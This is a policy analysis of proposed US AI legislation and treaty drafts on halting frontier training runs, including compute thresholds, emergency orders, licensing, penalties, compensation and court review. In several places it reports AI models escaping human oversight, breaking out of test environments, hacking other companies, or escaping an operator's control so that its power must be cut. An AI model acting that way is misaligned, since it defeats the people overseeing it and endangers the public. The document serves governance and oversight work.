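A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

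The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this adds very little to "catastrophic risk", because a risk of future harm is "present" as soon as it exists, even if the disaster is years away. That reading would suit a Secretary who wanted to act early. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and a court might well agree.

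The bill also leaves unclear how early in training the Secretary could step in. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose a run will use 3×10^26 operations at a steady rate over 90 days. It passes the threshold on day 30, and until then the company could argue that there is no frontier model to suspend. The bill's definition of a frontier developer weakens that argument but does not rule it out, since it includes companies that have "initiated the training of" such a model.

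The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This is odd, because the bill tells the Under Secretary to account for more efficient algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If a dangerous model needed only 5×10^25 operations in 2028, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal activities. Treaty partners would want to know whether this exclusion exempts a model trained for the American military.

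Supporters like that the bill relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to assess the largest developers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work better than fixed rules because AI develops faster than any law can.

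Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that the market for verifiers does not exist yet, so the government must do the checking at first and hand it over gradually, if at all. ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a September letter asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government. The objection is strong in the case of a halt, because a Secretary who has to justify an emergency order needs evidence about the model, and a verifier that depends on developers for business may be slow to supply it.

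Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still has no binding federal safety standards, though it leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it, but Trahan says they are still talking.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in early December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organisations.

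Licensing has a practical advantage over an emergency order because it puts the burden on the developer. A model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so the government doesn't have to discover a dangerous model and prove the danger in a hurry. A developer that expects a refusal may also decide against an expensive training run.

But a model can do damage before its release if thieves steal it, its developers use it in their own research, or it escapes their control. The September letter to the Senate cited incidents of models escaping human oversight and asked for checks before internal deployment as well. Requiring approval for release does not address these dangers or stop the training run.

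A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October set a higher bar. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The July FRONTIER text uses the same figures but would have the Commerce Secretary decide instead of a court.

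There is a respectable case for using a judge, since a court could have asked for evidence before the administration abruptly banned foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models in June. But Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

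In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let Washington block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

### The SAFE AI Act and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a general power over training. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft soon after. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

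Unlike the other bills, it would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make developers specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to model development. CAISI could also set minimum levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could use this to ban fully automated AI research.

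Limits on inputs would be much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because officials can check the planned amount of computing before a training run starts, while a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. If a company's last model used 2×10^26 operations, CAISI might insist on a bound of 4×10^26 for the next one. But under the current wording companies specify the bounds, so the effect of the limits depends largely on whether CAISI can reject a loose one.

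CAISI could arguably halt training altogether by setting the bound at zero, since zero is a bound and limits on computing are limits on inputs. But the bill also gives the Secretary a separate emergency power, which, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A developer would argue that Congress would not have required that danger for an emergency order if CAISI could reach the same result without it. The oil statute raises a similar problem about whether officials can use loans to avoid the finding needed for a sale. CAISI could more easily defend a bound that froze runs at their present size. That would slow progress but not stop it, because developers would keep finding more efficient methods.

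The sponsors argue that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. They promise due process and civil penalties, and Maloy stresses that developers would get clear rules.

Supporters' main criticism of the bill is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, the growth limits would not start until about September 2028. Some delay is reasonable, since CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but for the first 18 months might have to do so without the embedded evaluators who could best show that a model was dangerous.

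### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest proposal on September 23, 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had set rules for safety and review. The statute itself would impose the pause, so no official would have to make a finding about any particular model.

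*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

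The sponsors argue that a system smarter than people might act outside human control, and that nobody should build one just to find out. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The engineer did so because he thinks the present course will most likely end in catastrophe for humanity. Cappelletti also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

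The best criticism concerns the bill's list of "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six traits. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in September that current models can automate research, so by their account the bill would outlaw models that companies already have. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so an engineer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had one of the traits could go to prison.

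The sponsors may want to outlaw those models, but that would be much more than a ban on a future technology. A government that wanted partners to join a halt would also need a definition they could all apply in the same way. Limits on computing are easier to compare across countries than a judgment about what "could lead to" superintelligence.

Another weakness is that the length of the pause depends on the new department. An administration that disliked AI could leave the department half-staffed and prolong the pause, while one close to the industry could issue weak rules within months and end it.

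The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use allied coordination and export controls. This would direct the President to negotiate but would not give an agreement any effect inside the United States. If the negotiators agreed on stricter limits than the bill's, Congress would have to pass another law.

Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans will support it in the new Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, according to Reason, so the shorter bill would need a definition.

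California may act first. On December 7, 2026, legislators there introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Several leading developers are headquartered in the state, but a company might move the restricted work to Texas. The US Constitution also bars states from making treaties, so California could not commit to a halt with other countries.

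### What the treaty drafts ask of national law

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members limit the size of training runs and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. Each country would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The July FRONTIER text starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher than the ban, so the United States could not carry out the agreement with a law that uses that threshold.

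Unlike the oil treaty, this draft contains a standing ban, so most of the time nobody has to declare an emergency or make a finding. National parliaments could pass the whole prohibition, with its penalties, before the agreement took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires national prohibitions of this kind. A standing ban can also be slow to bind companies. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but did not pass its main implementing act until October 1998.

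A legislature would still have to choose whether its law adopts the cap as it stands at enactment or as the coalition later changes it. Under the first option, the country would need a new law if the coalition lowered the cap to 10^23. The second could be challenged for delegating lawmaking power to the coalition.

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement would halt dangerous progress while keeping today's safe applications available. They rely heavily on verification because they expect the parties not to trust each other, and they admit the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The ban on research is the hardest part to defend. Inspectors can look for large groups of chips, but a promising algorithmic idea may exist only in a scientist's notes. In the United States, a ban on publishing it would also face free-speech objections.

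The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a more conditional treaty in March 2025. Developers could train above a computing threshold under strict oversight, and an international network of national AI safety institutes would have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would allow more research than a standing ban, but the institutes mostly lack the legal powers it requires. In Britain, for example, Parliament would have to give the AI Security Institute power over companies or let a minister act on the institute's advice.

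### Could the United States carry out a 90-day halt?

Suppose the United States has joined an agreement that has its own technical body. After a serious incident, that body calls on members to stop every training run that has exceeded 10^26 operations for 90 days while it investigates. Twelve such runs are under way in the United States, and officials have evidence that two of them are dangerous. The table assumes Congress has already passed the proposal in question.

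| Proposal | What it reaches | Ground for stopping | Could officials stop all twelve runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Development and deployment | Imminent catastrophic risk from the model | No, probably only the two |
| MONITOR Act, approval rule | Release | Developer has no approval | No, though officials could keep the finished models off the market |
| Anthropic draft | Release and use | A judge finds an imminent threat of catastrophic harm | No |
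| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | Dangerous models | Serious and immediate danger | Probably only the two |
| SAFE AI Act, growth limits | Inputs to development | CAISI requirement, after 18 months | Arguable |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, during the pause | Advanced AI development | None needed | They should already have stopped |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after the pause | Superintelligence and precursor traits | Model has a banned trait | Only models with such a trait |

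The international body's findings would help the Secretary of Commerce justify an order under the FRONTIER or SAFE bills, much as an IEA request helps a president justify an oil sale. But the findings might not cover the other ten runs. Most of the American runs would then continue even though a partner country had stopped all of its own.

A Secretary determined to honour the agreement could claim that every large training run is dangerous until the investigation ends. This claim would be more likely to succeed under the loose July definition of imminent risk than under the SAFE bill's wording, but ten companies would have good reason to challenge it.

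The growth limits are the more promising basis for a collective halt because they could treat all twelve runs alike. But they would be slow to adopt, because federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take comments first, which often takes more than 90 days. CAISI might use the exception for urgent rules, but it would have to explain why the call from abroad was good cause for skipping those steps.

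## What a standby law for a coordinated AI training halt would have to contain

A standby law for a coordinated halt would let a named official stop every large AI training run in the country when an agreed international body calls for it. No state has passed one. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart. According to *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Congress would probably have to pass a law creating this power in the United States. No published proposal contains every part such a law would need, so the full list is an inference from oil and health law, supplemented by AI proposals where they exist.

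### Defining the training a halt would cover

Most plans for a halt define covered training by its total number of computing operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this number as a key determinant of what a large model can do. A company can calculate it before a run starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips used and the length of the run. The law should cover a run from its first day if the company plans to pass the threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not clearly do this. The law should also add up computation that a company splits between sites or stages. Otherwise a company could avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations by dividing a run of 3×10^26 into four equal stages.

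The threshold has to fall as training methods improve, so the law needs a way to update it. EPCA has no way to update its definition of the oil treaty, which remains frozen in 1974. But ordinary American rulemaking is slow. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for a second review. The total is seven to eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. A new form for collecting data from companies goes through a separate procedure, which the paper puts at up to 208 days, although the steps it lists add up to 268 if the last review is included.

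Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly. It would be safer for Congress to write its own exemption. It could, for example, let officials move the threshold at once anywhere between 10^24 and 10^26 operations and take comments afterwards, while keeping any larger change for itself. (The range is only an illustration.)

### The trigger and the finding

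The law should allow halt orders only after the treaty body has called a halt under its agreed procedure. Before any order goes out, a national official should also have to publish a finding that the body did so and that the halt covers training runs in the country. Compulsory oil-sharing under the US Energy Policy and Conservation Act (EPCA) works in much the same way. The official should not have to show that each run is dangerous, since a collective halt also stops runs that look safe.

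An American court will look for explicit authority in the statute to halt all covered training runs without proof that each one is dangerous. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. Aviation regulators have more freedom to act before they know the cause of an accident. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, the European regulator followed on March 12 and the United States on March 13, all before anyone had established why the second plane crashed.

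The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows the problem with leaving out the finding. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. The law firm Spencer Fane reported that five senators wrote on August 3 to ask what standards and legal powers supported such restrictions. A company can hardly contest reasons it has not seen, and a treaty partner cannot tell whether the same facts would lead to the same order again.

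### Who receives the order

A training run depends on the developer that starts it, the operator of the building and often a cloud company that rents out the chips. The law should let officials give orders to all three, in case the developer refuses or can't be reached. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, and in some cases operators of computing clusters, to be able to shut down a training run.

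Cutting the electricity is a poor substitute for such a law. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. They also note that in two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after the grid connection failed. Their analysis covers models already in use, which need far less computing than training does and can run at smaller, less visible sites, so a large training run should be easier to find.

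The order should specify the run, the chips and the deadline, and let other customers at the same site continue operating. It should also require the company to save the partly trained model and its logs, and forbid the company from continuing the run elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI systems after an incident, would require companies to preserve the model and its records. Recipients also need a way to verify an order, because forging one would be an easy way to sabotage a competitor.

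The order must require developers to stop training. In the 2026 oil release, European governments that lowered companies' minimum stocks left the companies free to keep the oil. An instruction to "take appropriate measures" would leave developers similarly free to keep training.

### Registration, inspection and practice

Officials cannot stop a training run they do not know about. Canada had no federal law requiring the provinces to report outbreaks, and the IEA lost American oil data in 1980 when an approval lapsed. EU oil law avoids this problem with a standing register of emergency stocks. An AI register would list large data centres, their owners and tenants, and each planned run above the threshold, with its dates and a contact who can stop it at any hour.

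*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require government approval before frontier training runs, along with usage reports and audits of data centres. A halt needs only advance notice of these runs, and an approval system would make the law harder to pass. Scher and colleagues also want countries to share the locations of large data centres before an agreement takes effect.

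Cloud contracts often forbid disclosing what a customer is doing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a draft American bill on data-centre reporting that would void such clauses where they conflict with required reports. The bill would also make detailed operating information public, but a halt register should stay confidential because thieves could use a public one to find the most valuable models.

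Inspectors need to count chips and read the records of what the chips are doing, but they do not need access to a company's research. The inspection power should therefore be narrower than the one British ministers proposed in October 2026. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes that proposal as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

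Everyone involved should also practise carrying out a halt. When the US Energy Department quickly began selling emergency oil in 1991, it had held a test sale three months earlier. A proposed British amendment would require data-centre operators to take part in emergency exercises and to have systems that can carry out a shutdown order, according to the news site TechRound.

### Antitrust and contract defenses

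Developers would have to discuss which runs to stop, how to save them and how to show that the chips are idle. Section 252 of EPCA is the obvious model for protecting those talks. But it did not cover planning for stock releases until 1998, so an AI law should cover planning and exercises from the start. This recommendation and the need for a contract defense are both inferences from oil law.

The law should specify who bears the cost of chips left idle by a halt, or the companies will spend years in court. If a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 90-day halt leaves it paying $432 million for chips it cannot use. If the law excuses the developer from paying, the cloud company loses the money instead. The law could also split the loss equally or leave it where the contract puts it. It should protect a developer that misses a delivery date because of the halt order.

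### Penalties

The same 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act's minimum penalty of $1 million a day would add about a fifth to that cost, and a developer ten days from finishing might pay it. The fine should be several times the cost of the computing, and executives who wilfully disobey should face prison. The law should excuse a company that did all it reasonably could to comply, as Dutch oil law does.

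Officials should also be able to make a company delete whatever it trained after the deadline. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission similarly ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models built on users' photographs, but Perez points out that the commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. In a halt, inspectors could compare later versions with the copy saved at the deadline.

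### A funded office and a named official

Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require the shutdown of a computer system to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts this could work in a real emergency, because so many officials hold the power. The American data-centre bill has a similar gap, because it names no federal enforcer. Nigeria's disease agency had the opposite problem before 2018, when it had the job but no statute to back its requests.

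The law should name one official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, and a deputy who can act if the official is absent. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The official's office therefore needs engineers and inspectors as well as lawyers. It also needs multi-year funding. The American oil dispute of 2000 was about whether annual funding could make up for expired powers, and a halt office would need both funding and unexpired powers.

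### Precedence over state law

A federal halt order should override any state law or state-court order that would keep a training run going or make a company liable for obeying. It can leave state safety and reporting laws in place. Relying on the states to carry out an international commitment is difficult, as in health law, where the United States accepted the 2005 International Health Regulations only with a reservation about its federal system. Congress can regulate AI companies directly, but the Constitution prevents it from ordering state officials to enforce a federal programme, so the federal office would need enough inspectors of its own.

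### Duration, renewal and restart

EPCA's lapses showed why the statute should be permanent, but each order should be short, and a limit of ninety days has good precedents. A presidential determination of an oil-sharing emergency lasts at most ninety days, and WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Each renewal should require a new published finding, and every renewal after the first should also require a vote in the legislature.

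The law needs separate rules for restarting training, which most proposals neglect. American regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, once they had listed the repairs each aircraft needed. That method suits the training run that caused the alarm. Other runs should restart automatically when the order expires, because a company whose run had no known fault would have nothing to repair. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists reversibility among the things that designers of a halt must consider.

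Some researchers propose chips that work only while a regulator keeps renewing their licence. These would make a halt much easier to enforce, but if a budget dispute closed the regulator's office, the licences could lapse and accidentally stop every training run in the country.

### One halt under four designs

Suppose a Texas developer starts a training run on January 15, 2027, and expects to finish on April 15. On March 1 (day 0), with the run half done, the treaty body calls a 90-day halt. The table assumes that the chips go idle two days after an order gains legal force. The waiting times are also assumptions, some taken from real cases.

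| Design | Assumed wait before the order has force | Chips idle | Share of run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | None | March 3 | 52% |
| National finding, 72-hour deadline | 3 days | March 6 | 56% |
| National finding, no deadline | 8 days, as for Germany's oil release order in 2026 | March 11 | 61% |
| Effect unless the legislature objects | 20 days | March 23 | 74% |
| Fresh vote, fast | 14 days, as when Britain restored its asset freezes in 2010 | March 17 | 68% |
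| Fresh vote, slow | 399 days, the time from the US signature of the oil treaty to EPCA | Too late | 100% |

Automatic effect is only three days faster than a finding with a deadline, which is about 3 percent of the training run, but it is the design most open to the objection that the legislature has given its power to a foreign body. If a judge suspended the order for a week to consider that objection, the delay would be longer than the time saved.

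The objection period would delay the order while giving Congress little control, because under the *Chadha* ruling the President could veto any objection. If the wait were 90 days, as EPCA requires for some company plans, the order would not take effect until May 30, even counting in calendar days. By then, the training run would have been over for 45 days and the halt would be ending.

A fresh vote gives an order the strongest democratic backing. It might come quickly after a public disaster, but it might not come if the evidence was secret or disputed, so other governments could not count on it.

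The best of these designs gives the official 72 hours to make the finding or publish the reasons for refusing, so partners at least know on March 4 whether the halt will go ahead. If the official makes the finding, the chips are idle from March 6 to May 30, and the developer finishes on July 9, 85 days late.

### Compensation for idle property

In October 1942 the US War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close, to free miners and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them. In 1951 the Court had required payment to a coal company whose mine the government had seized and operated. By analogy, the United States could probably order owners to leave their chips idle without compensating them, but would probably have to pay if it used the chips for its own work.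 A halt renewed many times would be harder to defend.

There is still a case for partial compensation. Companies with safe runs would bear a cost for everyone's benefit, and they would fight the order less if they could recover some of it. But full rent for twelve clusters like the one in the Texas example would cost about $5.2 billion for 90 days. Germany handled a smaller version of this problem with its levy for oil stocks, and a levy on large training runs could pay for a compensation fund. No AI proposal described by Perez or by Mark and Scher includes one.

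### Code and research as speech

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. American courts have often upheld limits on what software does when the limits did not depend on the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, a law that stops machines above a computing threshold should have a good chance of being upheld.

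A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher conclude that it would be a classic prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance, and courts would presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a limit on computing and restrictions on research that could undermine it, such as work on training across many small sites. The argument for restricting research is strong under a permanent ban, because better methods would eventually let a developer train a dangerous model below the threshold. A 90-day halt does not need these restrictions, because methods are unlikely to improve enough in that time to make the halt pointless. The statute should therefore state that it does not restrict papers, source code or teaching. It should also state that IEEPA's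 exemption for informational materials does not apply to orders that stop machines.

### Court review and due process

A halt has to start before a hearing, because otherwise most of the training run could be finished by the time a judge rules. American law allows this if a prompt hearing follows. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop surface mining that endangered the public, partly because a mine owner could get a ruling on temporary relief within five days.

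The AI Kill Switch Act would set a similar timetable. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have to answer within five days while the order stayed in force. Review in the D.C. Circuit would be available within 60 days. That is too long for a 90-day halt, and a 14-day limit for the ruling would be better. The standby law should send every case to one court, which could decide whether a run was covered and whether the official had given adequate reasons, and could release one company without releasing the others.

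Mark and Scher also advise regulators to state what right a developer has to build a model and when that right begins. A halt law could do this in one sentence, by providing that registering a training run gives the developer no right to finish it.

### The danger of abuse

A government with this power could use it against a company it disliked. The threat of an order might be enough, since a developer that feared losing three months to a competitor would have reason to settle a dispute over contracts or political speech. A court could later declare an order unlawful, but it could not restore the developer's lead. People who distrust standby powers can also cite the administration's action against Anthropic in June 2026, which it took without publishing its reasons.

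That example also supports a statute, because the government already has this kind of leverage and uses it without published limits. The most useful safeguard would be a rule that an order must stop every training run above the threshold, including the government's own. An official could not then single out one company, and a president who issued an order would have to give up government runs too. Some danger would remain, because a government could still threaten to support an international halt, or enforce one more strictly against its critics. But it would be hard to get a treaty body that includes rival governments to take part in a domestic dispute.

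### Acting on weak evidence

Evidence about a dangerous model is likely to be incomplete. Perez notes that developers usually know most about what their models can do, since they design the tests and interpret the results. A country behind in AI could exaggerate an incident to slow the leaders down. A halt based on a false alarm would cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars and make governments less willing to act on the next alarm. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes recent American proposals for leaving it unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown.

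Waiting for proof is also risky, as regulators recognised when they grounded the 737 MAX before they knew what was wrong with it. The law could require more evidence as the halt gets longer. The treaty body might stop runs for 14 days on credible evidence of a serious incident, which would cost the Texas cluster $67 million. To extend the halt to day 90, it would have to publish its technical findings and win a larger majority. The national official would check both decisions. No published AI proposal appears to use this two-step test.

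### Moving first

In September 2026 British peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the government refused because blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or developers built it elsewhere. The argument is even stronger for training, because a country that stopped its own runs would lose time and investment, and the dangerous model might still be built in a country that had not promised to stop.

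Parliament or Congress can meet most of this objection by passing the standby law now but delaying its halt powers until named states have equivalent laws in force. The registration rules could start at once, since they are useful even if no treaty follows. The United States passed EPCA before it formally accepted the oil treaty, and the law helped it show its partners that it could carry out its commitments.

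The law should attach a second condition to each halt, requiring major partners to let inspectors verify their compliance. In the Texas example, partners might have until March 15 to let inspectors confirm that their chips were idle. If a major partner failed to do so, the official could publish a finding to that effect and allow domestic runs to resume a week later, on March 22. *The Closing Window* likewise treats verification abroad as necessary for states to be confident that their rivals are complying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists inspections and reviews of computer logs as possible follow-up checks when a monitor raises an alarm.

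A government under pressure from its own companies could also use a reciprocity condition as an excuse to end the halt, by accusing a partner of cheating. The accusation should therefore go to the treaty body's inspectors first, and the week before release would give the partner time to let them in.

A halt law could also use trade as an incentive by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries that lack comparable protections. The data-centre moratorium that Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026 appears to do this for computing infrastructure, according to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*. European governments gave a date for their overdue oil only after the United States threatened to restrict diesel exports. If the export rule were written in advance, partners would know the consequences of delay before they joined.
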